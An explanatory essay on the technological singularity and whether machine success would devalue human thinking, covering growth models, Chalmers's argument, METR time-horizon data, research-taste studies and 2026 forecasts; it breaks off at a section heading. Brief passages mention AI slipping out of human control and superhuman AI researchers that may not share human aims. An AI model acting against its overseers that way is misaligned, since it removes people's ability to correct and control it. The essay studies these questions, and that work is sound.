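# Would a Technological Singularity or Machine Success Devalue Human Thinking?

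## The singularity, machine success and what it means to devalue thinking

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast, or goes so far beyond human minds, that nobody could predict what life would be like after it. Some researchers expect it soon, while others expect progress to slow down well short of it. A separate worry is that once computers match the intellectual achievements humans are proudest of, human thinking may lose its worth, or people may stop doing much of it.

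In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow. Within days the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), much of whose work is proving theorems, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the singularity had already begun, though unevenly, since he still unloads the dishwasher. His 13-year-old daughter had joked the day before that she had perhaps two weeks left if she wanted to become a mathematician. Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and wrote that if he proves more, it will be for enjoyment or edification.

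Aaronson's post combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that machines are overtaking human thought and will continue to do so. The second is that human thought will then be worth less, or that people will practise it less. Growth curves and test results help assess the first claim, but they cannot settle the second by themselves, because it also depends on what made thinking valuable. Aaronson gives up only one reason for proving theorems and keeps another.

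### Three meanings of "singularity"

In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mash three distinct ideas together under this word.

- Accelerating change, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, is the idea that technology feeds on itself, so that each century brings more change than the last. In its strong form the curves are smooth enough for forecasters to date inventions in advance.
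- An intelligence explosion, an idea of I. J. Good's that Yudkowsky shares, is a feedback loop in which machines that are good at designing machines build better ones, which do the same again. Yudkowsky compares the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction: it runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.
- A horizon of prediction is what Vernor Vinge had in mind when he coined the term. To know where a chess computer will move, you have to play at its level, so on the strong version of this view nobody can foresee a world run by minds better than ours.

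These ideas support one another in their mild forms but clash in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable and assuming that the new minds will not speed up chip design. A failure of Kurzweil's curves would therefore not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through software alone from loops that also need AI to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production.

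The arguments also depend on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth, which are easy to confuse. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period. If it doubles every 40 years, it will still be doubling every 40 years a millennium later, and it will be enormous but finite. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10, and so on, the periods add up to 80 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings by year 80.

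Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how size affects the growth rate. Under exponential growth, the percentage rate stays fixed as the quantity N grows (dN/dt = N/T, with T a constant). In the simplest hyperbolic case, the percentage rate rises in proportion to N (dN/dt = N²/C), which gives N = C/(s − t), a curve that reaches infinity at the date s. The usual explanation for such a curve is that a bigger economy has more capacity to innovate, and the innovations make it bigger still. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a pace unthinkable in the Middle Ages.

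The date of the best-known hyperbolic forecast has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the fit was serious. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve with newer data and found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 describes the years from 1700 to 2000 well. Population has departed from that curve since 2000, and he now expects it to peak around 2030. Three centuries of good fit therefore did not make the extrapolation safe. If a growth formula reaches infinity on some date, it must fail by then, but we can't infer from it how far growth will go first.

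### Five things "devalue" can mean

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used "devalue" in its economic sense. He wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no wage that a labourer could live on was low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The next one would "devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, while the average person would have nothing left to sell. Yet his answer was a society built on values other than buying and selling, which makes sense only if people have a worth that their price does not measure.

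An invented example helps to distinguish the meanings of "devalue". A translator earns her living by translating Portuguese medical leaflets into Finnish, and in the evenings she translates poems.

The market price of her work is what clients will pay for it, and it falls if a machine can produce usable leaflets for almost nothing. The instrumental value of her work comes from its effects, here that patients take the right dose. That value can remain even if the price collapses. If the machine's drafts still contain an occasional lethal mistake and she catches it, an hour of her work does as much good as before, even if fifty other translators are bidding for the same checking work and the fee has dropped to a tenth. Conversely, a law requiring a human signature on every leaflet would keep her in paid work long after her reading had stopped catching mistakes.

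Comparative standing is the worth or prestige a thinker has from ranking above others. A translator who was the best in her country at a pair of languages may still be the best person at it once a program does better. How much standing she has lost depends on whether she compares herself only with other people or also with programs.

Nobody pays for the poems, and other translations already exist. If finding her own way into a poem is worth doing for its own sake, it has final value, whatever happens to the market for leaflets. Mathematicians sometimes talk about their work this way. In Boston Review in June 2026, a number theorist recalled the Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes telling his queen that mathematicians do mathematics "because we like it". Liking comes close to final value but isn't quite the same, since a strict hedonist would say the mathematics is only a means to pleasure.

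Loss of practice is different because it changes what people do, rather than what the activity is worth. The translator might stop translating poems because she has to retrain as a nurse, even though the work would be as worthwhile as ever. Or translation could become commercially worthless while more people than before do it for fun.

Some of these distinctions are old. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) listed the fears that computers would cause mass unemployment, push people into a humiliatingly inferior role, and tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves. These correspond roughly to price, standing and practice. Burck added that the fear about decisions would no longer matter if machines did outthink us, because their judgements would be better than ours. That follows if the only reason to make one's own decisions is to get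 good ones. Anyone who sees final value in deciding for oneself will disagree, however good the machine's decisions are.

Separating the meanings shows that the forecast and the devaluation claim are logically independent. If AI reached the level of a competent translator and then never improved again, there would be no explosion and no horizon, but the translator's fees would still collapse. A full intelligence explosion would probably destroy the price of most human thought and much of its usefulness, but it would not obviously affect whatever is good about a person working out for herself why the list of prime numbers never ends. Someone who thinks it would has to explain how a machine's success could make her understanding less valuable, and the speed of the machine's progress does not explain this.

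Disliking the consequences of a singularity is not evidence against the forecast that one will happen. Alan Turing (1950) called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot do it. He noted that people seldom put it so openly, and suspected that intellectuals feel it most strongly because they value the power of thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and jokingly suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. Turing was right to dismiss the objection as an argument about what machines can do, but that does not show that the consequences would be harmless. By offering consolation, he seems to concede that someone may have lost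 something. Excitement about the singularity is likewise not evidence that it will happen.

### From Butler to December 2026

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, that people were breeding their own successors, and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." Humans would then stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and would probably be better off for it, since owners on the whole treat useful animals kindly. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, so it is hard to know how much of it Butler meant. He returned to the idea in his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, which suggests that humanity might become the inferior race and still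 be "infinitely better off", so envying the machines would be absurd. Whether or not he was serious, Butler recognized that humans could lose standing without becoming worse off.

By the 1950s people were putting dates on their predictions about machines. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, were bolder. Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the text of an address that Simon gave to an operations research society in November 1957. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. By then, he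 said, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. They had some grounds for confidence, since a program they wrote with J. C. Shaw had already proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, in at least one case more elegantly than the original.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. In 1964, three years before the deadline, Simon told *Fortune* that he stood by it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the speech instead of ten, and the important theorem took even longer. The psychology forecast is hard to score because "qualitative statements" about programs could cover a great deal. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon by e-mail about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon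 called the whole set of predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again.

He got the dates badly wrong, but he was right about the direction of progress in chess and mathematics. The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), took the episode as a sign that the most expert and imaginative people in a field tend to understate its difficulties, but allowed that overoptimism in 1957 did not prove later optimism baseless. It also judged that computers were still a long way from handling the full range of problems to which people apply their minds, though the gap has narrowed a good deal in the six years since then.

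As of December 2026, AI models hold conversations that people cannot reliably tell from a human's. They write software, produce images and essays on request, and work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision. In mathematics, they reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024 and gold in 2025, and during 2026 they proved results that specialists had wanted for decades. Judgements about their limits quickly become outdated. Terence Tao, who is among the most eminent mathematicians alive, uses these tools in his research. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, still placed deep conjectures out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, and described models that could solve a hard problem and then assert that all odd numbers are prime. By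 September, Aaronson had counted dozens of long-standing open problems solved by AI.

### Formal proof and Lean

Many of the new results come with a formal proof. An ordinary mathematical proof is written for experts and leaves them to fill in the routine steps. A formal proof spells out every step as a sequence of statements in a precise artificial language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and the last statement is the theorem. Checking the steps requires no understanding of the mathematics, so a computer can do it. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now prefer Lean, a language that comes with its own checking program. Programs of this kind began as tools for verifying software and hardware.

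Mathematicians took up proof assistants partly because human checking was breaking down. In 1998 Tom Hales completed a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that the grocer's way of stacking oranges is the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on more than 100,000 lines of computer code, and the journal's referees gave up, exhausted, after years of trying to verify it. Hales then organised a project to rewrite the proof formally, which took eleven years. As recently as March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as much work as writing it normally, though AI was already reducing that. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution runs to 166 pages. A model checked it in Lean, and a week later Aaronson doubted that any human had yet read and understood it.

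A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to make sure that it is the statement people cared about. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, according to which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version includes 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will accept a correct proof that the formal statement is false.

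The check also leaves out understanding, meaning a grasp of why something is true that is good enough to explain it, adapt it and use it elsewhere. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but teach the reader almost nothing about the surrounding mathematics. They describe a broader separation between intellectual products and the thinking once needed to make them. Mathematicians met an early case in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours suffice for any map. Frank Bonsall, a British mathematician, objected that the essential element of a proof was "our own personal understanding", which nobody could have while part of the argument was hidden in a box. Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof of the theorem, which removed any doubt that it was true but did not answer Bonsall's objection.

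## The case that technological progress leads to a singularity

The classic argument for a singularity comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

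Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If the machine is a better designer than any human, it can improve on human designs, but Good did not show how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. The best designer on Earth might still need a century to find a small improvement. Most of the later debate is about the size of the improvements and the time between them.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, introduced his term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and used it again in his influential 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2030. Of all these deadlines, only Good's and Yudkowsky's have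 passed. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, was more cautious. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

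1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a ban. A treaty that halted AI research would therefore not refute the argument, but one of the premises would be false if researchers kept trying and ran out of improvements to find.

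Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The premise needs less defence now than it did in 2010, although AI models' abilities remain uneven enough that people can reasonably disagree about whether they match an average human in every area.

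The second premise depends on how engineers make the AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, where better sex does not produce smarter babies. Brain emulation may be another, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a program or a system that learns. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so it fits this premise well.

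The third premise relies on Good's reasoning and on the assumption that Chalmers considered most crucial, the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. If instead a 10 per cent gain allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, every machine still designs a better successor, but even infinitely many generations add up to an improvement of only about 21 per cent. Machines can therefore keep designing better machines, as Good described, without producing an intelligence explosion.

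Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Any ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, is enough, as long as gains in it bring gains in the abilities people care about. Chalmers found that link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The link matters for interpreting the recent evidence, because machines have improved fastest at programming and mathematics.

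The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how many years each generation of machines takes to build. If each took twice as long as the last, a hundred generations would take a very long time. To address this, Chalmers further assumed that machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, started from time instead of generations. His law of accelerating returns, presented in a 2001 essay and developed in books in 2005 and 2024, is his version of accelerating change. He expressed the law for computing in a short mathematical form.

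Let V be the speed of computers and W the knowledge of how to build them. Speed is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), because people who know more build faster machines. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed (dW/dt = bV), because faster machines help people find things out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially.

Kurzweil then added that society spends more and more on computing. If the resources N grow exponentially too, at a rate k, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation (dW/dt = bNV), then the percentage growth rate of W is itself growing exponentially. The result is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent:

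W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

Here W₀ and N₀ are the starting values. If every constant and starting value is 1, the plain exponential reaches 7.4 at t = 2, while the double exponential reaches about 595. At t = 3 the double exponential is close to 200 million.

Neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The double exponential doubles at ever shorter intervals, but only finitely many times in any finite period. Kurzweil's equations therefore can't date the singularity, after which he expects people to have merged with machines, without a judgement about how much computing power would transform human life. He also assumes that a unit of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. Someone who thinks that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out will reject the constant b, and therefore the exponential.

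### A model of the feedback

Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what happens when the products of thinking go back into improving the thinker. A simple equation covers the possibilities:

dA/dt = cAᵖ

A is the level of technology, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how strongly A affects the speed of progress, so a 1 per cent rise in A speeds progress up by about p per cent. Dividing the speed of progress, cAᵖ, by A gives the percentage growth rate, cAᵖ⁻¹. This rate falls as technology advances if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

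Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 1. With p = 0.5 the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², which is polynomial growth. With p = 1 it is A = eᵗ, which is exponential growth. With p = 1.5 it is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², and the denominator reaches zero at t = 2.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

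A quarter of the way to the blow-up, the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest. An observer with noisy data could hardly tell the three curves apart at that point, which helps to explain why competent people expect such different futures from the same progress.

The value of p also affects the date. With these starting values the formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, corresponds to p = 2, as does the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population. Yudkowsky supposed that machine researchers double computing speed every two years of their own working time, so each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last and the whole series takes four years.

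Any such formula must fail by the date it gives for the singularity, so p must eventually decrease, and bottlenecks or diminishing returns could lower it sooner. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires p to stay above 1 only long enough for machines to far surpass human ability.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists have a head start on measuring p, because they had already studied how research effort turns into progress in other industries. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model by the economist Charles Jones:

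dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Now A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, and L is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra researchers at a given time, and β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays fixed, p is 1 − β. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the estimates of p are well below 1, so steady growth has needed an ever larger research effort.

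Automation could change the exponent p. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the effective number of AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 − β + λ. This exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning that doubling the research effort eventually yields more than one doubling of efficiency. With invented values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, automation would raise p from 0.6 to 1.2 and start an explosion. If β were 0.8, p would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and the growth rate would still fall over time. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion, contrary to what Good supposed.

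Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, including a 2025 one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, put the exponent below 1 unless another feedback loop adds to it. The dispute is therefore about how strong the loop through AI researchers has become.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's measure of the general ability of AI models. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. On those figures, p is still below 1. But Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find ample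 evidence that the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out passing the threshold in the near future.

They add, as Chalmers would recognise, that AI systems might become very good at the narrow skills that improve AI systems without improving as quickly at everything else. The loop could then keep accelerating inside the laboratories while medicine, law or physical engineering moved at a more ordinary speed.

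### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers chose human working time as their measure so that it would not depend on the arbitrary scale of a particular test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model should have a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take a person two hours.

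In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on many tasks, mostly in software, then gave AI models the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and harder tasks. It found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

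At that rate, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, which multiplies it by ten. A 27-hour horizon in November 2026 would become about 270 hours in November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks, though the model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. This projection assumes that the doubling time stays constant for a year and that human hours remain a sensible measure of difficulty for jobs so long that few people will ever do them under test conditions. It covers only software-like work in which somebody can check the answer.

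Tenfold growth every year is exponential, so the extrapolation does not itself show a runaway loop. The shrinking doubling time is more suggestive. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and that the recent pace is nearly twice as fast. The doubling time would be expected to shrink if p were above 1, but it also shrinks in Kurzweil's double exponential, where the cause is growing expenditure. AI companies have been spending far more each year, and have shifted a good deal of computing power into reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. Showing that AI itself is responsible would require separating its contribution from the effect of higher spending.

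The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. Early in 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection contained few very long tasks, and that METR had guessed the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR measured it on different tasks.

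*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the trend is real and continues, such an error would make little difference to a forecast, because a factor of 2.3 amounts to little more than four months of progress on a trend this steep. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had tended to give its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might alter the trend itself.

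A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap had been widening. Naam reconstructed the projected horizons from the Epoch index instead of using METR's direct measurements. He acknowledges the objections that the index may be a poor yardstick and that some of the office tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, it is hard to explain a gap of that size by the reconstruction alone. Epoch AI's own trial also supports the doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's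 work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Some of METR's new tasks called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Acceleration in these fields could be enough for a self-improvement loop, since AI research consists largely of programming, unless the loop also depends on somebody knowing which programs are worth writing.

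### Choosing experiments

Researchers call that knowledge "research taste". It includes choosing a problem, designing experiments to solve it, and drawing the right conclusions from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two skills on eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a small language model.

To separate the thinking from the programming, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model being tested describe each experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same for everybody, carried it out and reported back. Each attempt could use a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had at least two of them attempt each problem with the same coding agent and computing limit. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. If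 a model needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the human 40, its "compute multiplier" was 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, largely because results differed greatly between problems. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

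Progress has not accelerated when measured by the quality of each model's result when its budget ran out. On this measure, the doubling time has been 14.6 months since 2023. The measures can differ because the last improvements in a research project are slow. If an expert spends 20 hours gaining a final few points, a model with a slightly better recipe can match the expert's result in half the time but finish only slightly ahead. The saving is valuable to a laboratory that is short of computing power, but it is weaker evidence that models are about to find things that experts could not.

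Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. It identified none containing a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. The experts' solutions also contained no inventions, and 92 per cent of them only tuned or combined known methods. The absence of inventions may therefore reflect what eight short optimisation problems require more than a lack of creativity in machines.

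The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 figure is also probably too low, because the experts in the comparison could see their scores.

If these results carry over to the leading laboratories, they strengthen the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues counted only how better AI makes research labour more productive, but better taste would also make each hour of experimental computing yield more. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with this effect included, a fully automated laboratory would sustain its own acceleration over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still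 went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. The case for an explosion in the near future therefore depends heavily on removing people from research almost completely.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, expects this to happen soon. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecasters give probabilities of 35 to 65 per cent that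 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was a study of a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a stronger claim than that AI makes employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster employees do not create.

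Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the model, which they began revising, and to check the result itself. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

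*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some independent support from a small experiment. METR randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment compared two models on a single, easily measured task, and it does not show how much faster a whole laboratory works.

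Lifland and colleagues cross-checked their forecast with several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste puts the arrival of a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, after they discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Several of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on figures from the AI companies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

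In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Daniel Kokotajlo had recently lowered his own estimate of the horizon needed from three years of work to one, at an 80 per cent success rate (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the current pace, the 50 per cent horizon would take about 22 more months to reach a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, and the more demanding 80 per cent horizon would take longer. A superhuman researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 only if progress sped up further or if AI could replace human researchers at a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo supposed.

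The AI 2027 forecasters have a respectable but imperfect record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Because the group foresaw so much rapid progress and erred mainly by expecting it somewhat early, its 2027 forecast deserves attention, but its record also suggests allowing for some delay.

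The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In Chalmers's terms, it holds absent defeaters. Lifland and colleagues want a deliberate slowdown. They do not believe AI companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

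## The case that progress will slow before a singularity

A sceptic can accept that machines will match human intelligence and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes this case in the most detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He concludes that the singularity's defenders have not done enough to show that it is likely, though he doesn't think his reasons make it physically impossible.

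### The burden of proof

Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that the predicted growth in intelligence is extraordinary. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it grows that much in under 18 months. World population growth started fast and then slowed, which is a reason not to extrapolate such growth from a fast start.

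One reply is that growth has accelerated before. Roodman's long-run data on world output fit a hyperbola better than a steady exponential, so anyone who expects more acceleration is extending an old pattern. But von Foerster also extended an old pattern, and his population forecast failed, so history gives some support to both sides.

Another reply is that explosive growth need not last long. A reader of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarizes the paper, argued that a few days would be enough if they left humans no longer the smartest agents. The answer in the discussion was that a short burst would end as population growth does, with an impressive result that is hardly a break in history. The reader has a point, because people could lose control of events to machines only modestly better than themselves, especially if there were millions of copies. But this is a weaker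 claim than Chalmers's, which requires machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

A low starting probability should also change with new evidence, and much has appeared since 2024. The shrinking doubling times METR reports and its estimate that AI has sped up research at Anthropic are the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for. But they concern the start of the process, and his doubts are mostly about what happens later.

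### Ideas that get harder to find

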